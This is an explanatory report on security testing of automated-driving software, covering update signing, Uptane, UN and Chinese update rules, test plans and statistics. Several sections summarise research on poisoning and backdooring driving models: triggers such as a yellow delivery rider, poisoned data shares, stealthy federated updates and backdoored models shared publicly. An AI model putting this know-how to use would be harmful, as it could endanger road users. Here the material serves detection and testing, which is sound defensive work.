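In September 2026, five researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published a study of 413 reported vulnerabilities in automotive software. As Öz explains in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (2026), they took records from January 2022 to September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database and checked them against other security sources. They sorted the vulnerabilities by software type, severity and the stage of development at which each arose.

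According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, external applications (mobile apps, web applications and cloud services) had the largest share of the flaws, at 36.2%. Chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5%, and telematics, the software that records and transmits data about the car, for 14.8%. More flaws arose during coding than at any other stage, followed by design. About 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating.

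The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* describes a shift in reported flaws from the car's own computers to connected apps and cloud services. The share of reported flaws in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade. The researchers also found an increase when they applied the earlier study's method to the new records, so the shift is not just a result of new categories. But this is a change in the mix of reported flaws, and mobile apps and cloud services have also become more common in cars.

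The study does not measure how many cars an attacker could take over. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The study also cannot show whether cloud services are easier to attack than sensors, because the database would not normally list a poisoned model or a sign reader's weakness to altered signs.

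One cloud fault can affect many cars. In December 2024, it emerged that data from around 800,000 Volkswagen Group electric cars had been openly accessible for months (gHale, *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, 2026). The data included precise locations and owners' contact details. It gave no control over the cars, but an attacker could use such data to choose when and where to carry out a roadside attack.

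### What contestants broke into

Stronger evidence comes from attacks on real vehicles. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) covers 649 confirmed flaws, 592 from eight competitions in China and the rest from researchers' reports. The competitions involved 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Each team first practised with legitimate access to a car and its app, then had to repeat the attack on another car of the same model without that access.

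Of the 649 flaws, 37.8% were in cloud platforms and 32.0% in infotainment systems. Driver-assistance computers, gateways and smaller control units together had about 7%. The most common problem was poor access control, including 75 cases of weak passwords. Only two flaws allowed a forged upgrade, one in a control unit and one in the unit that handles the car's mobile connection.

The researchers found no flaws in sensors, but they counted only software flaws and left out flaws specific to autonomous driving, so this does not show that the sensors were secure. The low number of forged upgrades is also weak evidence about updates as a whole. The teams had about 15 days and tested complete vehicles from the outside, so they had little chance to examine the servers where manufacturers train and sign models.

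Both studies suggest that an attacker can find a flaw in a car's cloud services more easily than in its driving computer. But a flaw that reveals where a car is parked, or even one that unlocks its doors, does not let an attacker replace the car's perception model. The vehicles in the competitions connected to an average of 5.1 cloud platforms each, so a tester should begin by finding out which platforms can send updates or receive training data.

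### From a recorded drive to an installed model

A new version of the motorway pilot's model passes through eight steps before it is safely in use. Each step has its own threat. Testers can check the protection against it using copies of the data and a separate test fleet, without touching the live service.

| Step | Threat | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Someone alters recordings or stages misleading scenes | Signed recordings and a limit on each source's contribution | Submit altered and unsigned recordings |
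| Labelling | A labeller or supplier mislabels chosen objects | Independent second labels for a sample | Plant known errors and count how many reviewers find |
| Training | An intruder adds samples, or engineers start from a poisoned model | Fingerprints of all inputs and a list of approved starting models | Change one file and check that training stops |
| Packaging | A vulnerable library or a different model enters the package | Component list and a comparison with the training record | Swap the model and scan the components |
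| Signing | An intruder steals a key or requests a signature | Keys in protected hardware and two approvals | Request a signature with only one approval |
| Delivery | A false server alters or withholds the update | Signed instructions with expiry dates | Offer altered and expired packages |
| Installation | The car accepts an altered package or loses power halfway | Signature check, secure boot and a spare copy | Alter the stored weights and interrupt the installation |
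| Rollback | An attacker restores an old version with a known flaw | A minimum version number | Offer an old package with a genuine signature |

The collection of training data is hard to protect completely. Gupta and Passerone point out that an attacker could intercept the data on their way from the car. A signature from the car would reveal tampering in transit, but the car would also sign a faithful recording of a staged scene.

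The packaging step is closer to ordinary software security. A software bill of materials lists every component in a product, and a tool can compare the list with databases of known flaws. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that such a scan of Apollo found 1,532 components, 84 of which had known vulnerabilities. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a code scan of several open-source driving systems, in which complex modules with perception functions tended to contain more flaws. These scans can find a vulnerable library in the software around the neural network, but they do not examine what the network has learned.

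### Signatures, secure boot and rollback protection

A digital signature lets a car check who released a package and whether anyone has changed it since. The manufacturer first calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the package changes. It then uses a secret private key to compute the signature from the hash:

s = Sign(private key, H(package))

The car holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. It calculates the hash of the package it receives and checks the signature against it. If an attacker has altered even one weight in the model, the hash will differ and the check will fail. Reading the public key out of a car does not help an attacker, but a stolen private key would let them sign any package for the whole fleet.

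Secure boot repeats this check every time the computer starts. A small program fixed in the chip verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on. The model's weights have to be part of this chain. If the computer checks only its operating system, an intruder with access could replace the weights file, and the car would load the replacement at the next start. The Berlin team's attack on Tesla hardware got past this kind of protection, but an attacker would have to repeat it on each car.

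If version 42 of a model fixes a serious weakness in version 41, an attacker could try to reinstall version 41, because its signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in memory, where ordinary software cannot lower it, and the car rejects any version below that minimum.

A car must also be able to return to the old version if an update fails, which conflicts with this rule. If the car raised the minimum to 43 as soon as installation began and version 43 then failed to start, it could not return to version 42. It should raise the minimum only after the new version has started and passed its checks. If a fault appears weeks later, the manufacturer can release the old model again under a new version number. Testers should test recovery as well as the attack, because a car that blocks the attack may still fail to recover from a bad update.

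### Uptane

Uptane is an open design for vehicle updates, based on the assumption that attackers will eventually break into a server or steal a key. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed it from The Update Framework, a design for protecting ordinary software repositories.

Uptane divides authority between two repositories. The image repository lists every approved package with its hash, and the manufacturer signs this list with keys kept offline. The director repository chooses the packages for each car based on the inventory the car sends. Because it must respond to each car individually, its signing keys are online and easier to steal. The car's main update computer installs a package only if the signed information from both repositories agrees.

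An attacker who took over the director therefore could not make that computer install their own package. They might still send a car an approved but unsuitable package, so the car also has to check the package's version and intended hardware. Expiry dates on the signed lists protect against an attacker who withholds updates to leave an old flaw unfixed, if the car has a reliable source of time.

Uptane allows weaker control units to check only the director's signature. A perception computer is powerful enough for the full check, and a tester should confirm that it performs one. To do this, the tester can take over a test copy of the director and try to deliver an unapproved model, an old model and a model for different hardware.

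Uptane would not have stopped the attack on the motorway pilot's model package, because the attack swapped the model before it was signed. Both Uptane repositories would therefore have listed the swapped model as approved.

### What the update rules require

UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for preparing, checking and recording software updates, and to renew its certificate every three years. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects systems covered by the vehicle's type approval. The car must protect the update against tampering and, if the update fails, return to the previous version or to a safe state. The approved software on a car is identified by a number. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, authorities assess manufacturers mainly through audits and interviews.

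The agency names ISO 24089, published in 2023, as the closest standard. It is voluntary and sets out the engineering work in more detail, covering the organisation and its servers, the car's functions, the update package and the campaign that delivers it.

China's mandatory standard GB 44496, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *General Technical Requirements for Software Update of Vehicles* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2026 and adds test methods. Testers use the procedures in GB 44495 to check whether update packages are genuine and unaltered. They also attempt an update while each required condition is unmet, for example with too little battery power, and deliberately make an update fail to see what state the car ends up in. The manufacturer must keep its records for at least ten years after production of the model ends.

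A retrained model counts as a software change under Regulation 156, GB 44496 and ISO 24089. The first two define software as digital data and instructions, and a model's weights are digital data. ISO 24089 has no separate process for learned models, so new weights go through the same steps as other software.

A new model counts as a software change, but it does not necessarily need a new approval. Under Regulation 156, that depends on whether the model affects an approved system. For conventional code, engineers can often determine this by looking at which functions they changed. Retraining may change millions of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights which objects the network will now treat differently, so the manufacturer has to find out by testing. Under GB 44496, a new model does not in itself make the car a different type, as long as features such as the update system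 and its protections stay the same.

GB 44496 also requires a process to confirm the functions of updated software, and a manufacturer could probably meet this requirement with ordinary driving tests. The vehicle tests it lists cover how the update arrives and what happens if it fails, but not poisoning.

### How much data an attacker has to control

The clearest recent measurements come from *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), in which researchers poisoned the training data of a world model, a network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. A second network uses those predictions to plan the car's path. The researchers altered recordings so that a delivery rider in yellow approached the car and then disappeared from the following frames. The world model learned to predict that such riders would disappear. The researchers did not alter the labels for the car's path or the planning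 network's training data.

| Measure | Clean model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from the predicted scene | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Planned path continues when the car should yield | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both in the same test | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |
| Path error without the trigger (lower is better) | 37.2 | 33.7 | 33.8 |

Both poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary scenes, so a manufacturer choosing among the three on that basis would have picked a poisoned one.

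The 5% is the share of windows, or eight-frame sequences, that were poisoned in each pass through the training data. To reach that share, Shuai and colleagues prepared 2,613 poisoned windows, equal to about 9% of the 28,130 windows in the original training set. They used recorded drives and one open-source system, and measured planned paths rather than collisions.

Other backdoor attacks needed more access or more poisoned data. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can access the original training set and knows the model, and gives 10% as an example of a small poisoned share. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) tested shares of 10% to 40% on end-to-end driving models, using the movements of other vehicles as the trigger. The attacker also had to include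 counterexamples, because without them the model often misbehaved when the trigger was absent, which would make the attack much easier to discover.

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker controls the entire training process. The attacker trains a sign-recognition model with a backdoor and uploads it to a public platform, where a developer may download it as a starting point. This condition is the easiest to meet, even though it sounds the most demanding, because the attacker never has to enter a manufacturer's network. The difficulty is getting a manufacturer to use the model.

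Percentages from small research datasets are hard to apply to a manufacturer. If a company trains on ten million clips, 5% is half a million. If a public dataset supplies a tenth of the training data, the attacker would have to control half of that dataset to reach 5%. But engineers often adapt a finished model with a much smaller set of new recordings, as Shuai's team did, and an attacker may be able to control 5% of a small set. These experiments also don't establish whether the attacker needs a fixed percentage or just a certain number of examples.

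Companies can also increase the attacker's share of the training data by accident. Engineers commonly create extra training examples by rotating, combining or otherwise varying existing ones. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which studies public lidar datasets, warns that this can multiply poisoned samples too. The attacker in that study leaves every label correct, so reviewers who check only the labels would find nothing wrong.

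There is less evidence from physical vehicles. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes tests with cameras on a Baidu Apollo vehicle and a small ground robot, in which the robot mistook a right turn for a left one. The attack in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) steered a small robot out of its lane, but the test took place indoors at 1 km/h. These experiments show that a trigger that works on stored images can also work through a real camera, but not that an outsider could get poisoned data into a production model.

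### What a provenance record adds to a signature

A valid signature shows only that the holder of the private key approved a particular file, so a model poisoned during training still passes every later signature check.

A provenance record covers the earlier steps. It contains hashes of the recordings, labels, training code, starting model and finished weights, the test results, and the names of the people who approved each step. The system that carries out a step signs its part of the record. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, Wallace Ruiz of the testing company DEKRA recommends a similar inventory, called an AI bill of materials, to trace models and data from suppliers.

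For the motorway pilot, the most useful rule would be a simple comparison. The signing system should refuse a package unless the hash of its model matches the one that the training system recorded:

H(model in the package) = H(model at the end of training)

This rule would catch an attacker who swapped the model in the release system, unless the attacker could also alter the training record. A tester can check the rule by swapping in a harmless test model.

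Checking data against the record would not reveal poisoned data from an approved source, because the hashes would still match. But if it later turns out that a labelling supplier delivered altered data in March, engineers can use the record to find and withdraw every model that used the data. For a model downloaded from a public platform, the record may begin at the download, in which case the manufacturer cannot trace what happened before.

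### Looking for a trigger nobody has described

Behavioural tests can find some of what provenance records miss, but ordinary test drives are a poor way to look for a backdoor. If a trigger appeared by chance in one window out of 100,000, a test set of 6,019 windows, the size Shuai's team used, would have a 94% chance of containing no trigger. Even if it did contain one, a single failure would hardly change the average score.

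Testers can improve their chances of finding a backdoor by varying what they show the model. In the BadDreamer experiment, a rider in blue clothes set off the full failure in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. A team that placed many kinds of riders in recorded scenes might therefore have noticed a problem without knowing the exact trigger. It would need to run the same scenes through a trusted model to tell a backdoor from ordinary weakness.

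Comparing the new model with the previous release on identical scenes can also reveal a sudden change, such as a loss of accuracy on one type of vehicle, but it won't expose a backdoor that both versions contain. Training a second model without one supplier's data is more expensive but more informative, because the second model should lack any backdoor that came from that supplier.

Mathematical guarantees are possible in limited cases. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a limit on how far an attacker could shift a model by changing a given number of labels. In one example, the researchers trained a steering model on five videos and then adapted its final layers to a sixth, whose labels an attacker might have altered. The guarantee on steering error weakened as the number of suspect labels grew. The calculation assumes the first five videos are clean, which a manufacturer would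 have to establish in some other way.

A manufacturer can measure how well its checks catch poisoned training data by having an authorised team plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the data. The people who normally inspect the data and approve models then try to find the trigger, which would give a detection rate for each stage. The model trained on this copy must never leave the test environment, and the provenance system should mark it so that nobody can sign it for release.

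Releasing a model to a few cars first is a sensible precaution against ordinary faults and crude sabotage, but it gives little protection against a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until the whole fleet has the update before using the trigger.

### When customers' cars help to train the model

In federated learning, cars train on their own recordings and send the manufacturer changes to the model instead of the recordings. This protects privacy, but it lets anyone who controls a participating car contribute to the shared model. Signatures are again not enough, because a compromised car has a genuine identity.

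A common defence compares the changes from all the cars and discards those that differ greatly from the rest. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes this for a model that detects attacks, along with a record of where each change came from. The defence works only while the number of compromised cars stays below a limit. Above that limit, the paper proposes looking for suspicious trends in the accuracy of the whole fleet.

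An attacker can also make malicious updates look normal. *FedWM-Guard* (2026) considers compromised cars whose updates leave a world model's short-term predictions accurate but distort the longer-term predictions that the planner relies on. The filter has to tolerate some differences from the current model because honest cars sometimes send their updates late, and malicious updates can get through as a result. A manufacturer that uses this kind of training should therefore test predictions over the full period that its planner uses.

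### Rating a patient attacker

The motorway pilot's TARA did not include poisoned training data. Suppose an attacker adds samples to a public dataset the manufacturer uses, so that the pilot ignores a stationary vehicle carrying a certain mark. The impact is severe. The attack takes an expert (6 points) a month (4) and requires restricted information about which datasets the company uses (3), but only ordinary equipment (0). If almost anyone can contribute to the dataset, the window of opportunity might score 1. The total is then 14, which means medium feasibility. Combined with the severe impact, this gives a risk value of 4, the same as for the altered sign.

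That rating depends on two judgements. If the attacker has to control a large part of the dataset, the window of opportunity could score 10, which would bring the total to 23 and lower the risk value to 3. If the analysts count the time until the manufacturer retrains and releases its model, and this takes more than six months, elapsed time scores 19. With the original window score, the total is then 29 and the risk value falls to 2.

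Waiting takes little effort, so the attacker's hours of work are probably a better measure of difficulty than the months that pass. The manufacturer can measure what share of the data an attacker needs to poison. Its team could poison copies of the real training set at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, train a model on each, and record how many planted samples get past the company's checks and at what share the trigger begins to work.

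## A worked test plan, and whether perception tests can have a pass mark

A test plan for the motorway pilot has to turn each of its three rated threats into a claim that a test could prove wrong. One such claim is "No sticker that leaves an 80 sign readable to people makes the pilot adopt a higher limit", which a single sticker that works reliably would disprove. "The sign reader is robust" is too vague to test, because nobody could say which result would contradict it.

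### Three test cases

The plan below is as hypothetical as the car, and its numbers assume a manufacturer with a few weeks of track time.

| | Altered speed-limit sign | Spoofed lidar obstacle | Tampered model package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | No sticker that leaves an 80 sign readable to people makes the pilot adopt a higher limit | False points from a roadside laser do not make the pilot brake harder than 4 m/s² | The release system never signs a model that differs from the one the training system recorded |
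| Attacker's access | Public models and a bought car; in a second round, the pilot's own weights | A clear view of the lidar and its public data sheet | One release engineer's account |
| Test environment | Production camera and computer on a bench, then a closed track | Recorded drives, a lidar in a closed laser laboratory, then a track with false points added in software | A copy of the release system, and a car computer on a bench |
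| Normal baseline | The plain sign, and the sign with a meaningless sticker of the same size | The same drives without false points, and a real soft target that the pilot must brake for | A genuine package, which must pass and install |
| Number of trials | 60 patterns on the bench; the best three on the track, 30 approaches each | 30 track runs for each of five durations, from 1 lidar scan to 20 | 12 places to swap the model, three attempts each; 100 attempts between the check and the signature |
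| Measured effect | Share of approaches in which the target speed is still above 80 after the sign | Shortest false obstacle that causes hard braking, and longest that the laser can sustain | Whether the swapped model gets a signature, and how soon an alarm sounds |
| Stopping rule | Complete all 30 approaches even after a success, unless the track becomes unsafe | Raise the speed only after a full series without a loss of control | End a route at the first signature; end all tests if traffic reaches a live server |
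| Safety precautions | Safety driver, empty roadworks with soft cones, a count of altered signs in and out | Safety driver, no vehicle behind, no laser outside the laboratory | Harmless test model, isolated network, keys that customers' cars reject |
| Evidence kept | Video, camera frames, light levels, the signs themselves | Raw lidar data, object lists, planned paths, brake commands | Hashes, approvals, server logs |
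| Repeat when | The camera, the model or the rule for choosing between signs changes | The lidar, its firmware, the detector, the tracker or the braking rule changes | The signing software, the keys or the staff's permissions change |

The meaningless sticker tests whether the pilot misreads the sign because of the attack's design or would do so with ordinary damage too. If the pilot misreads any sign with a sticker on it, the attacker needs no expertise, and the threat is easier to carry out than assumed in the TARA. The second round, with the pilot's own weights, measures how much protection the manufacturer gets from keeping them secret.

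The three patterns that score best on the bench go on to the track, and only the track results count towards the reported success rate. The top pattern out of 60 probably scored well partly by luck, so its bench results would exaggerate how well it works.

The lidar case is split into two tests because nobody should aim a laser at a car travelling at motorway speed. On the track, software adds a false obstacle to the lidar data for a set number of scans, and the testers find out how long it must last before the pilot brakes hard. In the laboratory, they measure how long a real laser can keep a convincing obstacle in the data of a stationary lidar. If the pilot brakes hard only after five scans and the laser can keep the obstacle there for only two, the claim stands, even though a stationary lidar is easier to hit than a moving one. If the laser can keep it there for ten, the claim is in doubt,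 but the testers still don't know whether an attacker could do the same to a moving car. Mirrors need a separate case on the track because the car's movement determines how long a reflection lasts.

The real soft target is there because a car that ignored every obstacle would pass the spoofing test.

The package case needs few repeats because software usually does the same thing each time. The exception is testing whether an intruder might swap the file between the comparison of the two models and the signature, because success in that short gap can depend on timing. The plan leaves out physical attacks on the car's own signature check, such as the voltage disturbance in an example from GlobalPlatform (2025), an industry body for secure hardware and software. Those attacks have a different starting point and need their own case.

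Before booking the track, the testers should check that they will have the access the plan assumes. PRISSMA, a French project that ran from 2021 to 2024, developed ways to evaluate automated vehicles that use AI. According to its *Tests report on the security and efficiency of the communications*, one team had to abandon some planned security tests of vehicle communications because the equipment was a black box that the team could not configure to sign and encrypt messages.

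They should also decide beforehand how to count a run in which the safety driver brakes. Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues describe PRISSMA's track tests with an automated Renault Zoe in *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*. In one series, a dummy pedestrian stepped out in front of the car, and the researchers reported a collision rate of 48%. In several of those runs the driver braked by hand and the car did not touch the dummy, but the 48% appears to count them as collisions. This is a sensible way to count, but the report should explain it and give separate figures for actual collisions and for runs in which the driver braked.

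The record of each test case should also include the exact software version and calibration files. PRISSMA's *Report on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems* (Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues) lists configuration and calibration data among the assets that need protection against alteration. Testers also need these details to compare sessions, because recalibrating the camera between them may change the results independently of the attack.

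### From a finding to a fix

Suppose one of the three stickers works on the track. The invented record below follows it from discovery to repair.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Sticker pattern 17 makes the pilot read an 80 sign as 120 |
| Version | Model 42, with the test car's camera firmware and calibration files attached |
| Preconditions | Access to the sign; dry road, daylight; no inside knowledge |
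| Effort | One expert, nine days, ordinary printing |
| Result | 22 of 30 approaches over three days |
| Baseline | Plain sign 0 of 30; meaningless sticker 0 of 30 |
| Effect on the car | Entered the roadworks at 118 km/h on average |
| TARA rating | 10 points, high feasibility, major impact, risk value 4 (unchanged) |
| Cause | The pilot acts on one confident reading, and the map agrees with it because 120 is the normal limit there |
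| Fix | Model 43, with a retrained sign reader; on seeing cones or temporary lane markings, the pilot slows to 80 until two signs in a row allow more |
| Retest, same pattern | 0 of 30 approaches |
| Retest, new patterns | 40 designed on public models: none worked. 20 designed with the pilot's weights: one worked in 11 of 30 approaches when placed on two signs in a row |
| Side effects | In 6 of 50 ordinary drives, the pilot slowed for cones stored beside the road |
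| New rating | 17 points, medium feasibility, risk value 3 |
| Status | Open; engineers to reduce the false slowdowns, and a second team to review the remaining attack |

If the testers had repeated only the original pattern, they could have closed the record after 30 clean runs. The new patterns show that the repair made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The rating falls because the attacker now needs the weights, which the manufacturer treats as sensitive information. Feasibility would remain medium even if the attacker extracted the weights from a second-hand computer, as in the earlier example.

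The side effects belong in the same record because the repair changed how the car drives and could endanger the traffic behind it. PRISSMA's *Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process* (Marliere, Habib and colleagues) separates three steps: diagnosing a fault in AI software, correcting it, and demonstrating that nothing else got worse. For this fix, the last step would mean repeating the ordinary driving tests as well as the security ones.

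### What each test environment can establish

| Environment | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software replay | Whether a new model handles exactly the same recording better than the old one | What would have happened next, because the recording does not change when the car brakes |
| Simulation | How an error affects braking and steering in thousands of situations | Whether a real sensor would produce that error |
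| Hardware bench | Whether the real sensor, computer or update software accepts the attack | The effects of speed, distance and weather |
| Closed track | Whether the complete car does something dangerous under the stated conditions | What happens elsewhere, since each run is slow and expensive |

PRISSMA measured how much these differences matter. Piperno and colleagues filmed 100 people walking through a street scene in a chamber that produces artificial fog. They then made a digital copy of the scene, added computer-generated fog to the clear-weather recordings, and replayed some of the material in front of a real camera. They ran one detector, YOLOv3, on all of it and gave it a score that combines missed people and false detections, where 1 is perfect.

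| Source of the images | Clear weather | Medium fog (23 m visibility) | Dense fog (10 m visibility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people in the fog chamber | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Digital copy of the scene | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Real recordings with digital fog | – | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Digital copy, replayed to a real camera | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Real recordings, replayed to a real camera | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

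The digital copy was a good substitute in clear weather, but it made detection in dense fog too easy. The replayed recordings of real people were useless, because the detector scored 0.09 on scenes where it had originally scored 0.93. Piperno and colleagues blame the projection equipment, which could not reproduce the original range of brightness. Yet the average contrast of the replayed images was fairly close to the original (0.66, compared with 0.76), so a simple image-quality check would probably have missed the problem.

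If a security team showed its altered signs on a similar screen, it might report a near-perfect hiding attack only because the camera could not read any sign on that screen. The plan therefore uses printed signs on the bench and runs the unaltered sign through the same set-up.

Another PRISSMA method suits the lidar case. The Zoe drove on a real track while software merged virtual cars and pedestrians into its lidar data in real time. The car physically braked and steered, but there was nothing for it to hit. Testers could insert the motorway pilot's false obstacle the same way. The method needs an accurate measurement of the car's position, because any error puts the virtual object in the wrong place. It also assumes that the attacker can produce the false lidar points, so the plan still needs the laser laboratory to test that.

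The British Secure-CAV consortium built a bench that, according to a Semiconductor Engineering article, combines a car simulator, a real instrument cluster, programmable chips that watch for unusual traffic, and a model of the car's internal network that runs mostly in software. For the motorway pilot, such a bench could help test forged messages between computers, but testers would have to add a camera or lidar to examine perception. The same article recommends moving to a fully digital model of the vehicle and claims that a sufficiently faithful one gives results equivalent to track tests. PRISSMA's fog scores are a good reason to check that claim separately for each sensor and kind of weather.

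The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on making such tests comparable. *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles* (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024) reports that at a workshop in September 2023, NIST described a perception testbed whose reference objects are traceable to international units of measurement. If two laboratories using such objects get different results, they can check whether the difference comes from the car or from the size of the target.

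NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is building a second testbed for hostile and unusual road conditions, along with a public dataset. According to NCCoE's *Autonomous Vehicle Vision*, the project measures both perception and motion forecasting outputs, so it should be able to trace an attack's effects beyond the detector. The centre was still drafting its guidelines in June 2026, so manufacturers could not yet use them as a procedure.

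### How many trials are enough

The retest in the sample record produced no successes in 30 approaches. The attack might still work occasionally, and the testers can calculate how often. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials, this gives about 9.5%. An attack with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of 30-trial test series.

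| Independent trials | Upper bound with no successes | Upper bound with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 7.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.6% |

To bound the attack's success rate below 1%, testers need 299 trials with no successes, or 473 if they allow one. At three minutes per approach, roughly the pace of Wang's team in the car-park tests, 299 approaches would take about 15 hours for one sticker on one car. Even a 1% success rate may be too high. In the earlier example, about 600 cars with the pilot passed the altered sign each day, so about six a day could enter the roadworks too fast.

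The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve. In one PRISSMA scenario, a virtual car approached the Zoe from behind at high speed. It hit the Zoe in all ten runs on 15 February 2024, but the Zoe steered out of the way in all ten runs the next day. Piperno and colleagues report that they kept every parameter constant across the two days, but something must have changed, perhaps the calibration or how accurately the Zoe tracked the virtual car.

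A team that tested only on the second day would have calculated an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate of a car that had crashed in every run the day before. Ten runs in one afternoon share the same light, calibration and software state, so they may be worth little more than one trial. The sign case therefore spreads its approaches over three days. Using a second car and a fresh print of each sticker would also help.

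Independent trials don't extend the result to other conditions either. Thirty clean approaches in dry daylight don't show how the system would perform in rain at dusk. The detector in the fog chamber went from nearly full performance at 23 metres' visibility to almost none at 10, and PRISSMA did not test the range in between, where the limit must lie. In clear weather, the score also fell from 0.93 to 0.83 when people carried something large, such as a cardboard box or an open umbrella.

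Piperno and colleagues estimate that testing with one standard dummy, as consumer crash-avoidance tests usually do, has an error of more than 16%, and that using 15 different people would reduce it to about 5%. These percentages are rough, because the average scores in that exercise do not match those reported elsewhere for the same people. But the advice to test with a varied sample also applies to road signs, which differ in age, dirt and reflectivity.

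The testers must also decide what counts as one trial. If they drive past one sticker 299 times, they learn only about that sticker. To learn what share of all stickers would work, they have to treat each new design as a trial. If none of the 60 patterns on the bench had worked, they could have concluded that fewer than 5% of patterns made in the same way would. But even if only one pattern in 100 works, an attacker with time to try 300 in private has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

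### What a pass mark would need

The testing company DEKRA has suggested what a pass mark for perception might look like. In a 2026 presentation, its cybersecurity specialist Wallace Ruiz proposed that a stated attack pattern, within a stated limit on how much it changes the input, must not raise the prediction error above a stated bound. In symbols:

error(x + δ) ≤ η for every δ in A with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

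Here x is the normal input, δ is the attacker's change, A is the set of attack patterns in the test, ε is the limit on the size of the change, and η is the largest error allowed.

The proposal would extend SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN 17927:2024* (2024) describes SESIP as a European standard for evaluating the components of connected products, such as operating systems and secure storage. The developer states which security functions a component has, a laboratory tests them, and a certification body checks the test plan and the results. One aim, according to Forestieri and Wallace (2026), is a method that does not depend on a single tester. SESIP has five levels, and the proposal calls for stronger attacks at the higher ones.

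| SESIP level | How evaluators test an ordinary component | Proposed test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They check the developer's self-assessment for consistency | None given |
| 2 | Penetration test without source code | Random changes, or publicly available attack tools |
| 3 | Source-code review and penetration test | Current attacks designed for the particular application |
| 4 and 5 | Methodical analysis against attackers with moderate or high capability | Formal or semi-formal arguments that the model is robust |

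TrustCB, a certification company, points out that level 2 is the highest a closed product can reach without its developer's cooperation. A car manufacturer that buys a sealed camera unit would therefore need the supplier's help to get past level 2.

Level 2 could be a very weak test of a sign reader. Random changes rarely resemble a pattern that an attacker has optimised, so a model could handle thousands of them correctly and fail on the first real attack. Public attack tools are much more demanding, so a laboratory reporting a pass should state which of the two it used. At the top levels, a mathematical argument can cover every change within the limit, including ones nobody has tried, but only if engineers can express the limit mathematically. That is straightforward for small changes to each pixel but difficult for a crumpled sticker in evening sun.

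The formula also leaves several choices to whoever writes the test. A complete pass mark for the altered sign might read: "Two experts have 20 days and the model's weights to design stickers that cover at most a tenth of the sign. With the most effective sticker they find, the car adopts a wrong speed limit in fewer than 1% of approaches at 80 to 130 km/h in dry daylight, with 95% confidence."

The words "for the worst sticker found" matter most. Averaging would have improved the vulnerable car's result in the production tests by counting the four patterns that failed, although an attacker would use one of the two that always worked. Advertisements should also not present a component's pass mark as one for the vehicle.

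For the spoofed obstacle, the limit could be a number of false points and a duration. The tampered package does not fit the formula, because the attacker replaces the model instead of altering its input. Its pass mark is simpler, since the test passes if the release system does not sign the wrong model.

Much of the groundwork is still missing, including, according to Wallace Ruiz, a catalogue of attack methods for AI and rules for retraining and model updates. DEKRA has a commercial interest in the scheme because it sells evaluations of this kind, but it has been frank about what the scheme lacks. GlobalPlatform, which runs SESIP, is drafting requirements for automotive image sensors and expects to finish them in late 2026 or early 2027. These would cover the camera's chip but not a complete driver-assistance system, which Forestieri and Wallace list only as one of several useful next subjects.

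A draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, prEN 18282, covers poisoned data and adversarial examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it will give objective criteria for deciding whether a countermeasure achieves its purpose. It went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027. A general AI standard is unlikely to specify how large a sticker a speed-limit reader must withstand, so vehicle specialists would still have to set such limits.

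### Fixed attack sets or adaptive testers

A laboratory can run the same attacks on every car or let its experts look for new ones. With a fixed set of attacks, manufacturers can compare their results, and engineers can repeat the whole test overnight whenever they retrain a model. The ATLAS lidar benchmark uses a fixed set.

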